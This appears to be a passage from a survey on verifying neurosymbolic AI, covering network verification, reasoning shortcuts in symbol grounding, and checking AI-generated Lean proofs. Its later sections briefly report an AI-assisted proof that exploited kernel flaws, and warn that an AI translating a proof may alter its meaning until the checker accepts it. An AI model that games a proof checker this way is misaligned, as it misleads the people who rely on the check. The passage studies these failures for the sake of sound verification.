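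Manginas and colleagues correctly conclude that the exact problem is NP^#P-hard. NP^#P is the class of problems that an NP search could solve if it could get the answer to any counting problem in one step. They describe one way to solve the problem, a search through the corners, but don't show that every way is hard. A special case does show this. Suppose some symbols can have any probability from 0 to 1 and all the others have probability ½. Finding the maximum then means choosing true or false for each symbol in the first group so that the rules hold for as many combinations of the second group as possible. This is E-MAJSAT, a problem known to be as hard as any in NP^#P.

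For comparison, verifying a ReLU network alone is NP-complete, so as far as anyone knows, adding a reasoner makes the exact problem harder in the worst case. Compiling the rules into a circuit in advance removes the counting problem and leaves only an NP search for each image, but for some rules the circuit is enormous.

### Adding digits and stopping at lights

Manginas and colleagues used a system in which a network reads several handwritten digits and a symbolic component adds them. The network read 98% of single digits correctly. The researchers tried to prove that the system would still give the right sum if every pixel value changed by up to 0.001. Both methods in the table used interval bounds for the network. For the addition rules, one method searched for the exact extremes and the other used interval bounds again.

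| Digits in the sum | Proved, exact bounds for the rules | Proved, interval bounds for the rules |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 90.60% | 90.60% |
| 3 | 86.17% | 86.11% |
| 4 | 81.33% | 81.21% |
| 5 | 78.31% | 76.67% |

The share of sums that could be verified falls as the sums get longer, mostly because more digits have to pass rather than because of the rules. If each digit independently had a 95.2% chance of passing, two digits would both pass 90.6% of the time, which matches the two-digit result. Five digits would all pass 78.1% of the time, very close to the result with exact bounds. Using interval bounds for the rules lowers the share by less than two further percentage points.

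The exact search was much slower. With changes of up to 0.01, it did not finish a single sum of five or six digits in 72 hours, even though it could use up to 1,024 threads. The interval method completed every experiment on one thread. Manginas and colleagues also tried Marabou, an exact network verifier, which couldn't process the combined system because it didn't support some of the operations. It took an average of 314 seconds to verify the network on just one digit. (α,β-CROWN would have been a tougher comparison.)

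For the driving experiment, Manginas and colleagues took 3,143 frames from 22 real dashcam videos, choosing only frames in which the car had obeyed the rules. They kept a fifth of the frames for testing. The two networks had six layers each and were about 97% and 96% accurate.

| Largest change to a pixel value | Frames on which they proved the property |
|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 96.82% |
| 0.00005 | 92.68% |
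| 0.0001 | 82.64% |
| 0.0005 | 6.21% |
| 0.001 | 0.00% |

These changes are tiny. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, as is usual, the smallest difference an ordinary image file can record is 1/255, or about 0.004. The method could not prove anything for changes a quarter of that size.

A result of 0% doesn't mean that the system would break the rules, because the interval bounds may have been too loose. The networks also hadn't been trained to be verifiable, and Manginas and colleagues expect that such training would allow verification under much larger changes. The method took only 0.09 seconds per frame, which left time to compute tighter bounds. Nearly all the difficulty arose in the networks because the circuit for the driving rules is so small, so even a perfect method for handling the rules would barely have changed the result.

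### A car in a crosswind

Symbols help more when they describe what happens around the network. *Vehicle* (Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues, 2024) uses the example of a car on a straight road six metres wide. A crosswind pushes the car sideways, and the wind speed changes by at most 1 per time step. A sensor measures the car's distance from the middle of the road with an error of up to 0.25 metres. At each step, a small network receives the current reading x and the previous reading y, and its output c(x, y) is added to the car's sideways velocity. The goal is to prove that the car never leaves the road.

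The network needs to satisfy only one condition. If x and y are both between −3.25 and 3.25, then

|c(x, y) + 2x − y| < 1.25.

To see why this is enough, combine the equations for position, velocity and wind into one:

next position = 2 × current position − previous position + c(x, y) + change in wind.

By the condition, c(x, y) equals −2x + y plus a number between −1.25 and 1.25. With a perfect sensor, −2x + y would cancel the two positions. Sensor errors can leave up to 2 × 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.75, and the wind adds at most 1. The car's next position is therefore less than 0.75 + 1.25 + 1 = 3 metres from the middle, which is still on the road. Its readings are then at most 3.25 again, so the same argument applies to every later step.

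This is a proof by induction over time, and it holds for every controller that satisfies the condition, however the network works. A network verifier checks the condition, which involves only two inputs. If engineers retrain the network, they only have to repeat that check. By contrast, tools that track a network and its surroundings together, step by step, usually give guarantees only for a limited time.

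The proof benefits from something like systematicity in the model of the car, where the same equations apply at every step, just as the interpreter for sentences used the same rule at every depth. The network need not be systematic at all, provided that it meets the condition.

### From metres to input vectors

The condition is in metres, but the network's inputs are not. Networks learn best when their inputs are on a similar scale, so the program converts each reading from metres to a number x₀ = (x + 4)/8 or x₁ = (y + 4)/8. A reading of −3.25 becomes 0.09375 and one of 3.25 becomes 0.90625. The verifier therefore has to prove that, for all x₀ and x₁ between these two numbers,

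2.75 < output + 16x₀ − 8x₁ < 5.25.

An engineer who knows about cars can check the original condition, but will struggle to recognise it in this form. Daggitt and colleagues call the lack of a practical way to connect the two the embedding gap. A complete proof needs three statements:

1. The whole system is safe if its controller meets the condition in metres.
2. A controller meets the condition in metres if its network meets the condition on input vectors.
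3. This network meets the condition on input vectors.

Interactive theorem provers, in which people build proofs with a computer checking each step, work well for the first statement. Network verifiers work well for the third, but neither kind of tool suits the second. Before Vehicle, people typically wrote the requirement separately for each tool, and nothing ensured that the versions agreed.

Vehicle is a language for writing the requirement once, in metres, together with the conversion. Its compiler translates this into a penalty for training the network, a set of queries for Marabou, and a statement for a theorem prover. Daggitt and colleagues have proved the first two translations correct, but not the third.

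Vehicle can prove only what Marabou can, so the 2024 version rejected nonlinear conditions. It also needs a requirement that someone can state precisely, and Daggitt and colleagues say it doesn't easily apply to language or computer vision. The conversion from metres is a simple formula, but nobody has a formula for turning "a pedestrian is crossing" into a set of images.

### Keeping a drug below its limit

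*Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice* (Daggitt, Komendantskaya and colleagues, 2026) describes a version of Vehicle that works with four theorem provers. Besides the car, it includes a second example, a device that gives a patient the antibiotic vancomycin. The device's network has two hidden layers of 128 and 64 units and chooses each dose from the patient's temperature, age, weight, white blood cell count and current drug concentration. The concentration must never exceed a safe limit, however many doses the patient gets.

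The network must keep the current concentration plus the peak that the new dose would cause by itself within the limit. The device waits until each dose has peaked before giving another, so the amount from earlier doses can only fall after the new dose is given. The new dose adds at most its own peak, so the total stays within the limit until the next dose. By induction, the same holds for all later doses. The full proof of this argument takes about 1,200 lines because the concentration follows exponential curves. Marabou proved that the network meets the condition.

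The proof is a considerable achievement, since the concentration changes continuously and the proof has no time limit. It assumes a simplified body consisting of a single volume of blood. A network that always chose a dose of zero would also meet the condition, so the proof doesn't show that the treatment works.

Daggitt and colleagues justify their method by saying that a network "admits no semantically meaningful decomposition". That is too strong as a general claim, because Wu and colleagues found separate directions for names and values in a trained transformer. But the method doesn't depend on the claim, since an engineer can leave the network in one piece whether or not it has meaningful parts.

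### Code that carries its proof

Proof-carrying code is software that comes with a proof a computer can check. *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* (Komendantskaya, 2025) extends this older programming idea to programs that call networks. Such a program would come with proofs of all three statements, in a language that keeps them consistent with the code.

In her example, one car follows another. If the rear car closes in at speed v and brakes at a rate of B, the gap shrinks by v²/2B before the car stops getting closer. The network therefore has to brake at a rate of at least B whenever the gap is larger than v²/2B, and one can then prove that the cars never collide. This is a toy example, since the car always brakes. Even so, the condition contains v², so the 2024 version of Vehicle would have rejected it. Some newer verifiers can handle such conditions.

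The theorem prover's conclusion also depends on the network verifier being correct. In the 2024 version of Vehicle, the prover took Marabou's result as an assumption and checked only that the network file had not changed since. Marabou can instead produce a certificate that a much simpler program can check. For each case, the certificate gives numbers by which to multiply the inequalities so that they add up to a contradiction such as 0 ≤ −1. The first checker had no guarantee of correctness, but researchers later wrote another in the theorem prover Imandra and proved it correct. Komendantskaya lists certificates for other verifiers and for probabilistic guarantees among the work still to be done.

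Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, want to apply the same division of labour to vehicles and drones that use large language and vision models. They propose to verify what each component may assume and must deliver, and whether information keeps its meaning as it passes between components, but they don't expect to verify the models themselves. They warn that a mistake in turning perception into symbols can have the right format and still invalidate all the reasoning that follows. Their paper sets out a research agenda and doesn't yet offer a verified system.

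### A tree of networks that became one network

Dividing a system into parts makes a proof easier only if the verifier can use the division. NN4Sys, a set of problems in the annual competition for network verifiers, provides an example where it can't. Some of its networks replace the index of a database, which takes a search key and returns the position of the matching record. The original design is a tree in which a first network uses the key to select one of several second networks, which then predicts the position.

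Each second network handles only some of the keys, which seems ideal for a proof by cases, but Ladner and colleagues report that the "switch" from the first network to one of the others is inconvenient for verifiers or unsupported. The designers therefore trained one larger network to do the whole job. The earlier solution, described in *The Second International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2021)* (2021), was to merge the networks of both stages with some handmade layers.

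The single network suits the verification tools, but a proof about it doesn't apply to the tree. *A Robust Optimisation Perspective on Counterexample-Guided Repair of Neural Networks* (2023) keeps the tree and gives each network its own specification. The first network must choose a block of records at most one away from the right one. Each second-level network must meet error bounds for the keys in its own block and for any others that the first network sends to it. As in the crosswind example, the system already had separate parts, but someone had to specify what each part had to guarantee to the others.

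### Replacing the network with a decision tree

One can also use a network to train a decision tree and then discard the network. *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018) does this with a method called VIPER. The tree selects an action through a series of tests, such as whether a ball's speed is above 2. VIPER runs the current tree in a game, records what the network would have done in each situation, and trains a new tree on all the examples so far. It gives more weight to situations in which a wrong action would do more harm.

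For the video game Pong, VIPER produced a decision tree that played perfectly and had 769 nodes, 385 of them endpoints. Each endpoint covers a box of inputs, so finding how much an input can change before the action does requires measuring the distance to at most 385 boxes. This took under 2.9 seconds for each of five situations. On a network with the same seven inputs, the 2017 verifier Reluplex took 12, 136, 641 and 649 seconds for four of them and ran out of time after an hour on the fifth. Network verifiers have become much faster since, so the difference would probably be smaller today.

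Bastani and colleagues also tried to prove that a 31-node tree would never lose a simplified version of Pong. They only had to show that a ball starting in the upper half of the screen always returns there within 40 steps. The tree had played 50 trial games perfectly, but they found a counterexample when they attempted the proof. A ball that starts near the edge can get past the paddle as it moves back and forth. They added one node by hand to handle such cases, and the proof then succeeded in under five seconds. A network is much harder to repair locally, because changing a weight can affect its behaviour on many other inputs.

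The original network did not lose in that situation, though it may have had other failures that nobody found. So copying the network into a tree introduced a mistake, which verification caught. The final proof is about the tree, and it is useful because one would deploy the tree rather than the network.

The tree's inputs were numbers, such as the ball's position and speed, that first had to be extracted from the screen. If a network extracts them, that network needs its own guarantee. Larger tasks also need larger trees. For a simulated running robot, the tree had 9,757 nodes and scored slightly below the network (4,014 against 4,189). Bastani and colleagues report no proof about this tree.

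*Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning with Formally Verified Exploration* (Anderson, Verma and colleagues, 2020) uses symbolic policies during training as well. The aim is to keep a system safe while it learns by trial and error, but verifying a network after every update would take too much computation. In each round, the method therefore turns a verified symbolic policy into a partly neural one, improves it, and converts the result back into a safe symbolic policy. It never verifies a network directly, and in many of the paper's tests it stayed safe where a standard method for constrained learning did not.

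### Do programs also cope better with new situations?

Researchers have often claimed that learned programs also do better than networks in situations unlike their training. *Common Benchmarks Undervalue the Generalization Power of Programmatic Policies* (Rajabpour, Aghakasiri and colleagues, 2025) re-examines the experiments behind this claim. In one experiment, a program and several networks learned to drive on a single simulated racetrack and then had to drive on others. The program finished every new track, while all the networks crashed.

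But the networks had also driven faster. Rajabpour and colleagues trained new networks with a reward that gave less weight to speed. Of 30 networks trained on one track, 13 learned to complete it, and about three quarters of those also completed a new track on which the earlier networks had crashed. Of 15 trained on a harder track, four learned to complete it, and all four also completed both new tracks. In another experiment, robots had to carry out tasks on a much larger grid than in training. A simple network that received only the few observations available to the programs, plus its own last action, solved four of the five tasks perfectly, while the programs solved two.

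On these benchmarks, the programs' advantage came from slower driving and fewer distracting inputs, and networks could have both. The experiments didn't test whether programs are easier to verify. Rajabpour and colleagues suggest looking for a real advantage in tasks that need a memory such as a stack or a queue. But programs with an unlimited queue can compute anything a Turing machine can, so Rice's theorem applies to them.

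## Can it be guaranteed that the symbols mean what they should?

One can sometimes prove that a neurosymbolic system will learn the right meanings for its symbols, but the proofs make strong assumptions and bound only the average error. Without such a proof, a system may satisfy all its rules and give the right answer every time while its symbols stand for the wrong things.

The problem comes from the usual way of training systems in which a network supplies a reasoner with symbols. Labeling every symbol in every image is expensive, so developers typically supply only the right final answers. Training then adjusts the network until the reasoner's answers match, without checking the symbols the network produces along the way.

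### Pedestrians and red lights

*Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of a car that must stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light, and may otherwise go. Suppose its network reports every pedestrian as a red light and every red light as a pedestrian.

| What is there | What the network reports | Answer | Right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
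| Neither | Neither | Go | Go |
| Pedestrian | Red light | Stop | Stop |
| Red light | Pedestrian | Stop | Stop |
| Both | Both | Stop | Stop |

More training data wouldn't help, because the table already covers every possible situation.

This is a reasoning shortcut. To define the term, let g be the list of concepts really present in an input, α(g) the list that the network reports, and β(g) the answer that the rules give for a list. In the simplest case, where the network always reports the same list for the same g, α is a reasoning shortcut if

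α(g) ≠ g for some g, but β(α(g)) = β(g) for every g in the training data.

Swapping the two concepts is only one of many shortcuts. The network must report "neither" correctly, but it can report each of the three stopping situations as any of the three. That makes 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 mappings, of which 26 are shortcuts. If the network also reports green lights, and the car may go only when the light is green and there is no pedestrian or red light, then seven of the eight possible combinations mean "stop". In that case 7⁷ = 823,543 mappings give every right answer, and only one is the intended mapping.

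Marconato and colleagues stress that a shortcut does no harm if the system only needs to give right answers under the same rules. Its explanations will be wrong, though, since the car will report that it stopped for a red light when there was actually a pedestrian in the road. The shortcut becomes dangerous when the rules change. Suppose engineers put the same network into an ambulance, which may drive through red lights in an emergency but must still stop for pedestrians. When a pedestrian steps into the road, the network reports a red light, the reasoner correctly applies the new rule, and the ambulance drives on.

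Verification doesn't reveal the swap either. In the driving system that Manginas and colleagues verified, the formula for the rules treats "car in front" and "red light" alike, so each of their proofs would also hold for a network that had swapped the two. Accuracy in tests suggests that the networks hadn't swapped them, but that evidence is separate from the proofs.

A network can also satisfy a rule by never reporting that the rule's condition is met. *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems* (2026) points out that a rule of the form "if P, then Q" holds whenever P is false. A network trained mainly on the rule "if there is a red light, brake" could therefore learn never to report a red light.

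### Eight ways to read four digits

Whether shortcuts exist depends on the rules and the training data, so one can look for them before training any network. Takemura, Inoue and Nishino (2026), in *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning*, treat this as a puzzle with constraints. In their example, a network sorts images of digits into four groups, n₀, n₁, n₂ and n₃, which it should read as 0, 1, 2 and 3. It must give each group a different digit, but all it learns about them is that

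n₀ + n₃ = 3 and n₁ + n₂ = 3.

The network can read n₀ as any of the four digits, which determines n₃. It can then read n₁ as either of the two remaining digits, which determines n₂. This gives 4 × 2 = 8 readings. In the order n₀n₁n₂n₃, they are

0123, 0213, 1032, 1302, 2031, 2301, 3120 and 3210.

The first is the intended reading and the other seven are shortcuts. Adding the constraint n₁ = 1 forces n₂ to be 2, which leaves only 0123 and 3120. Also adding n₀ = 0 leaves only the intended reading. Further sums can also exclude the shortcuts without naming any digit. For instance, n₀ + n₁ = 1 leaves 0123 and 1032, and n₀ + n₂ = 2 then excludes 1032.

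Takemura and colleagues trace shortcuts to symmetries in the rules. If you exchange 1 and 2 in any of the eight readings, you get another of the eight, just as exchanging "pedestrian" and "red light" makes no difference to a rule that joins them with "or". They prove that if the rules allow only one reading, no two values can be exchanged in this way.

Rules can allow a shortcut even when exchanging any two values would break one of them. Suppose the values 0, 1 and 2 form a circle, with 0 following 2, and the only rules are that n₁ comes just after n₀ and n₂ just after n₁. Then n₀, n₁ and n₂ can be read as 012, 120 or 201. Exchanging two values in any of these readings breaks a rule, but moving every value one step round the circle gives another reading that fits. Takemura and colleagues leave open which general conditions on the rules are enough to exclude every shortcut.

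Deciding whether a particular set of rules allows only the intended reading is coNP-complete. A problem is in coNP if every "no" has a proof that can be checked quickly, and here that proof is a second reading that fits the rules. Verifying a ReLU network is also coNP-complete, with a counterexample as the proof. But the difficulty of checking the rules lies entirely in the symbolic part, since the network's weights aren't part of the problem. Counting the shortcuts is #P-complete, and choosing the smallest set of extra constraints from a list of candidates is NP-hard.

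In practice, the search took about half a second or less on each of eight benchmarks, four of which are in the table. A simple procedure fixed the meaning of outputs one at a time until all the shortcuts in the third column were gone. The last column gives the number of outputs whose meaning it had to fix.

| Benchmark | Outputs | Shortcuts | Shortcuts if each output has a different meaning | Meanings to fix |
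|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-Half (sums of digits from 0 to 4) | 5 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| MNIST-EvenOdd (sums of selected pairs of digits) | 10 | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Kandinsky (patterns of shapes and colours) | 8 | 10,000 or more | 3,455 | 8 |
| BDD-OIA (driving) | 21 | 10,000 or more | 10,000 or more | 21 |

For the driving benchmark, the procedure had to fix the meaning of every output, so the rules contributed nothing to the grounding. But Takemura and colleagues used only a handful of made-up examples, and the full training set might exclude many of these shortcuts. On a second driving benchmark with 21 outputs, they report that the procedure failed within 100 steps, which is odd because fixing all 21 meanings one by one has to succeed.

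Their analysis also assumes that the network has already sorted the images into the right groups. Fixing the meaning of a group is easy in theory, but labelling one image as a 1 doesn't ensure that a real network will recognise the next 1.

### Adding rules

Symmetric rules cause shortcuts, so an obvious remedy is to add rules that break the symmetry. Marconato and colleagues suggest a rule that a light can't be red and green at once. If the training data include pedestrians in front of green lights, a network that has swapped pedestrians and red lights will label the light both red and green, which breaks the rule.

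However, the new rule still allows a network that reports a pedestrian whenever there is a pedestrian or a red light, and never reports a red light. In the ambulance, this network would err on the side of caution, by waiting at red lights even with nobody in the road. *Soft Ontology Priors over Latent Concept Posteriors for Weakly Supervised Neuro-Symbolic Learning* (2026) likewise finds that extra background knowledge helps only if it resolves an ambiguity that the answers leave open.

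Suppose a network learns to add from two examples, 4 + 5 = 9 and 3 + 2 = 5. It could read 4 as 3, 5 as 6, 3 as 1 and 2 as 4, and still get both sums right. Marconato and colleagues propose training it on the products as well, which excludes this reading because 3 × 6 is 18, not 20. They say that only the intended reading then remains, but swapping 4 and 5 changes neither the sum nor the product, and neither does swapping 3 and 2. Asking the network which number is larger would rule out these swaps, because order matters for "larger than" but not for addition or multiplication.

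### Labelling some of the symbols

The most direct remedy is to give the network the meanings of some of the symbols. *Right for the Right Reasons* (Andolfi and Giunchiglia, 2025) compares several ways of doing this on MNIST-EvenOdd, where the network is given two handwritten digits and trained only on their sum. The comparison used three standard methods of connecting a network to rules: DeepProbLog, Semantic Loss and Logic Tensor Networks. The scores in the table measure how well the network recognised the individual digits, with 100 being perfect.

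| Remedy | DeepProbLog | Semantic Loss | Logic Tensor Networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Label every 4 and every 9 | 1 | 22 | 12 |
| The same, plus a reward for using all the digits | 96 | 31 | 98 |
| Label one image of each digit and train on altered copies first | 55 | 42 | 39 |
| Label one image of each digit and use prototypes | 96 | 98 | 95 |

Labelling every 4 and every 9 takes far more labels than labelling one image per digit, but it helped little by itself. How the network used the labels mattered more than how many there were.

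In the prototype method, which Andolfi and Giunchiglia introduced, the network turns each image into a vector. The vector of the labelled 3 becomes the prototype for 3, and the closer a new image's vector is to that prototype, the higher the probability the network assigns to the image being a 3. Training therefore has to satisfy the rules and also account for similarity to the labelled images. A network that classified every 3 as a 5 could still get the sums right, but it would have to place the vectors of its 3s near the prototype for 5.

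*Soft Symbol Grounding for Prototypical Concepts* (Galván-López, Upreti and colleagues, 2026) reports similar results with a different training method, which searches among the readings that fit the rules. For example, nine pairs of digits from 1 to 9 add up to 10, and the prototypes help to choose the right one. With one labelled image per digit, accuracy on single digits was 96%, compared with 27% for a search guided only by the network's predictions. On small Sudoku boards made of handwritten digits, the figures were 99% and 32%.

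The method works less well when some concepts have no label. On a task with three shapes and three colours, Andolfi and Giunchiglia's DeepProbLog system scored 25 without labels and 94 with one labelled image per concept. The score fell to 65 when one concept had no label and to 42 when two had none.

On the driving images of BDD-OIA, the score rose only from 8 to 16, even though Andolfi and Giunchiglia labelled 126 images for all 21 concepts. The spread around each score was about as large as the score itself, so even this improvement could be due to chance. Prototypes work if images of the same concept end up close together and apart from the others. It is reasonable to expect this of single digits but not of street scenes, which can contain a pedestrian, a traffic light and much else at once. Marconato and colleagues list ten remedies, but nobody has shown that any of them prevents every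 shortcut on this benchmark.

Large pretrained models could supply labels cheaply, but Marconato and colleagues warn that such models sometimes get even basic visual concepts wrong. They also cite a finding that language models asked to write both the symbols and the program for a task can invent badly grounded symbols and still get most answers right.

### Systems that know which symbols to doubt

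If a system can't avoid a shortcut, it could at least signal which of its symbols are doubtful. Suppose a network sees the digits 1 and 0 and learns only that they differ. What it has learned fits both (1, 0) and (0, 1). According to *A homotopy-type-theoretic generalization of neurosymbolic inference* (2026), the network should ideally spread the probability evenly over the readings that the data can't distinguish, which here means 50% for each.

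Most of these systems can't express that state. They compute a separate probability for each symbol and multiply them. If each digit has a 50% chance of being 1, then (1, 0), (0, 1), (0, 0) and (1, 1) all get 25%. The system then gives only a 50% probability that the digits differ, although the training answer shows that they do. Training therefore pushes the network towards full confidence in one reading, which may well be the wrong one.

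Marconato and colleagues describe a method called BEARS, which gets around this by training several networks. The networks are trained to assign the symbols differently while still getting the right answers, and their symbol predictions are then averaged. If one network labels pedestrians as red lights and another does the reverse, the average is uncertain about both, but it stays confident about green lights if all the networks agree on them. In experiments, BEARS identified the doubtful symbols better than other ways of estimating uncertainty, and 5 to 10 networks were enough. A later method, NeSyDM, did as well or better with a single network.

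This also reduces the work of labelling, because people can label the doubtful symbols first. But it doesn't remove any shortcut by itself, and agreement between the networks doesn't prove that the symbols mean what they should, since the networks may all have learned the same shortcut.

### What it takes to prove the grounding

Marconato and colleagues report a theorem that if the rules and training data allow no shortcuts, as defined above, then every system that fits the answers perfectly also has the right symbols. A perfect fit must cover all the inputs that can occur, not just a finite training set. The theorem assumes that the image determines which concepts are present, that the rules give exactly one answer for each list of concepts, and that the reasoner is less certain when it mixes lists with different answers.

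A further result, by Wang and colleagues, covers finite training sets. It applies when a system uses the same network to read each of k images separately, and the rule gives a different answer for k copies of each digit. Addition meets the second condition, because 0 + 0, 1 + 1, 2 + 2 and so on are all different. A rule that outputs only whether two digits differ does not, because it gives the same answer for two 0s as for two 1s.

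When the condition holds, enough correct answers will ground the digits with high probability, without anyone labelling a digit. But the number of answers the theorem requires grows at least as fast as 1/ε^k, where ε is the acceptable error rate for the digits and k is the number of images. For an error rate of 1%, this factor is 10,000 with two images and 10 billion with five. The requirement grows this fast because the condition guarantees a wrong answer only when the network misreads k copies of a digit in the same way, which may happen very rarely.

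Reading the images separately greatly reduces the number of shortcuts. Suppose the input is two binary digits and the rule is about whether they differ. A network that reads the pair as a whole has 15 shortcuts, while one that reads each digit separately, in the same way, has only one, which is to swap 0 and 1. In the worst case, a network that reads everything at once needs labels for every combination of concepts, which for the 21 yes-or-no concepts of BDD-OIA means 2²¹, or about two million.

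This is systematicity inside the neural part of the system. If a network reads a digit the same way wherever it appears, a label for that digit in one pair carries over to all other pairs. If it can treat each pair as a separate item, like an entry in a phrase book, it can be right about every labelled pair and wrong about the rest. But a street scene isn't already divided into objects, so another network has to find them, and it can make mistakes too.

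Even where these results apply, they don't amount to verification. An error rate of 1% is an average over inputs like those in training, so the network could still be wrong about any particular image. Proving that it reports every pedestrian would first require a formal definition of the images that contain a pedestrian, and nobody has such a definition.

### Systematic reasoning about the wrong things

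The reasoner in these systems has the classical architecture that Fodor and Pylyshyn defended. With suitable rules, if it can process "the cyclist is behind the pedestrian", it can also process "the pedestrian is behind the cyclist". Suppose the network has swapped the two concepts. The reasoner can still process both sentences and draw the same inferences, but each sentence now describes the situation the other should describe.

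This doesn't refute Fodor and Pylyshyn. Their argument is about how representations relate to one another, and a system can get all those relations right whatever its symbols refer to. How symbols connect to the world is a separate question, which the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad called the symbol grounding problem in 1990. Rules do narrow down what the symbols can mean, as the digit sums show, but they can't rule out a different assignment of meanings that satisfies them equally well.

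It does not favour networks without symbols either. A network trained only to output "stop" or "go" has no symbol for pedestrians that could be wrong, but it also has nothing that a requirement about pedestrians could refer to. Explicit symbols let an engineer state such a requirement, but the requirement then depends on an assumption about what the symbols mean.

How much this matters depends on the symbol. The proof that a car stays on the road in a crosswind also relied on grounding, because it assumed a limit on the sensor's error. An engineer can check that assumption with a tape measure, but there is no comparable way to measure how closely what a network labels "pedestrian" matches actual pedestrians.

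## Can checking the output replace verifying the network?

Checking the output can replace verifying the network for some tasks. Suppose someone asks a network for two factors of 8,633 and it answers 89 and 97. Multiplying them confirms the answer, regardless of how the network found it or whether it could factor any other number. If a program does the multiplication and discards every answer that fails, users see only correct answers, even if the network guesses at random.

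Verification proves that P(f(x)) holds for every x in some set, where f is one particular network. With an output checker, the claim is

for every network f and every input x, if the checker accepts f(x), then P(x, f(x)) holds.

Proving this requires examining only the checker, which may be a short program and stays the same when developers retrain the network. The claim could hold even if the checker never accepted anything. The method also works only for properties that a program can check. If the network answers that a number is prime, the checker has no factors to multiply, so the network would have to supply some other evidence with its answer.

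### Proofs in Lean

In mathematics, the evidence can be a formal proof. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) defines this as a proof checked exhaustively, usually by computer, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. In Lean, a program called the kernel checks the proof. If the kernel accepts it, the statement in the file follows from the definitions and axioms the file uses. An author can leave a gap with the keyword "sorry", but Lean can list every axiom a theorem depends on, and the gap shows up in that list.

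AI-written proofs need more care, because building a Lean project runs code that could tamper with the check. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* classes unreviewed AI-generated proofs as potentially malicious and recommends checking them with a tool called comparator. Someone trustworthy first writes a file that contains only the statement, and the AI submits its proof in another file. Comparator then checks that the statement and all the definitions it depends on are the same in both files, that the proof uses only permitted axioms, and that several independently written kernels accept it. This still assumes that Lean's logic is sound, that comparator and the isolated environment in which it builds the proof work properly, that no bug affects all the kernels at once, and that the statement is the intended one.

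Kernels do have bugs. In July 2026, Lean's kernel accepted a "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, which says that the halving-and-tripling program always stops. Lean's creator, de Moura (2026), reports in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* that the proof was produced with AI assistance and exploited two unrelated flaws, one in the official kernel and one in an outdated version of an independent kernel. The official kernel, though thoroughly symbolic, dropped part of an expression in certain nested definitions before checking it. The developers had a fix an hour after the bug report. But a checker has to be right about every possible output, because a network that makes enough attempts may find even a very rare one that exploits a flaw.

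### Refuting the Exponential Time Hypothesis

The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis in October 2026 shows how much a checker can do without any knowledge of the network. Models at OpenAI and Anthropic found their algorithms on October 16, Anthropic's with 14 million tokens of output, according to Novaknown's *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (2026). Nobody had to show that either model reasons reliably about algorithms, or work out which structures inside it produced the argument. Lean accepted both companies' formal proofs, and that settled their correctness. (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026), in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, show that many lower bounds that relied on the hypothesis survive in slightly weaker form under an older one.)

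What Lean checked for OpenAI is not quite what OpenAI's paper states. As Popular AI (2026), in *Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?*, explains, the exponent of the running time in the paper grows like n · log log n / √log n, whereas the Lean theorem has (log log n)² in place of log log n. The weaker theorem is still enough, because its exponent also falls below cn eventually, for every constant c > 0. Dividing that exponent by n leaves, up to a constant factor,

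(log log n)² / √log n.

With logarithms to base 2, this is about 0.39 when log n is 2²⁰ and about 0.0015 when log n is 2⁴⁰. But the Lean proof doesn't establish the faster running time in the paper.

Someone also has to compare the formal statement with the hypothesis researchers had in mind. Anthropic kept its statement file short to make this easy, though at first only AI models had compared its Lean proof with the printed one. A volunteer, Totó Busnello, then read both companies' formal statements by hand. Another, Carlos Toledo, reported checks that connect the idealised machine the Lean proofs use to measure time to a model of an ordinary computer. Within days of the announcement, Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali also posted simpler proofs. Fortnow, in Computational Complexity, suggests starting with O'Donnell's.

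### Correct proofs of the wrong statement

Nobody has to read a formal proof to trust it. Hales mentions Anthropic's formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which has 13 million lines and was generated in 11 days. The statement of the theorem takes only a couple of lines, but those have to be right.

Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) shows how a formal statement can go wrong. Someone writes that aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ for all natural numbers a, b, c and n with n ≥ 3. This looks like Fermat's Last Theorem, but it is false, because Lean counts 0 as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. The mistake would do little harm, since nobody could prove the statement. A mistake that makes a statement too easy to prove is worse. If the writer tried to exclude 0 but typed a < 0 instead of a > 0, no natural number would meet the condition, so the statement would be trivially true and Lean would accept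 a very short proof of it.

A Lean expert would notice either mistake in such a short statement. Other statements are much longer. The company Axiom produced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a famous theorem of algebra, and its statement relies on about 5,600 lines of definitions. The author of Xena had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the hardest of these. And of the 290 results that OpenAI published with Lean code in October, around 38 had code that didn't even state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI never claimed that it did. (Lean code is valuable all the same. The three papers from that release with a known sign error, which led to their retraction, had none.)

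A formal proof also doesn't show that the written argument accompanying it is correct. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *NAVIER–STOKES LOST IN TRANSLATION*, warn that an AI translating a proof into Lean can change its meaning until Lean accepts it. They conclude that OpenAI's Lean proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, doesn't match OpenAI's written proof. Such a mismatch is a problem for anyone who wants to learn from the written proof. But if the formal statement expresses the theorem correctly, the theorem is still true, even if the Lean proof uses a different argument.

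### Proofs about an operating system

Engineers use proof checkers on software too. The core of the operating system seL4 has about 10,000 lines of C, and verifying it took about 20 person-years and over 100,000 lines of proof in Isabelle, another theorem prover. One of the theorems is that if the system has no dangling pointers (references to memory that no longer holds the intended data), it still has none after it swaps two access permissions.

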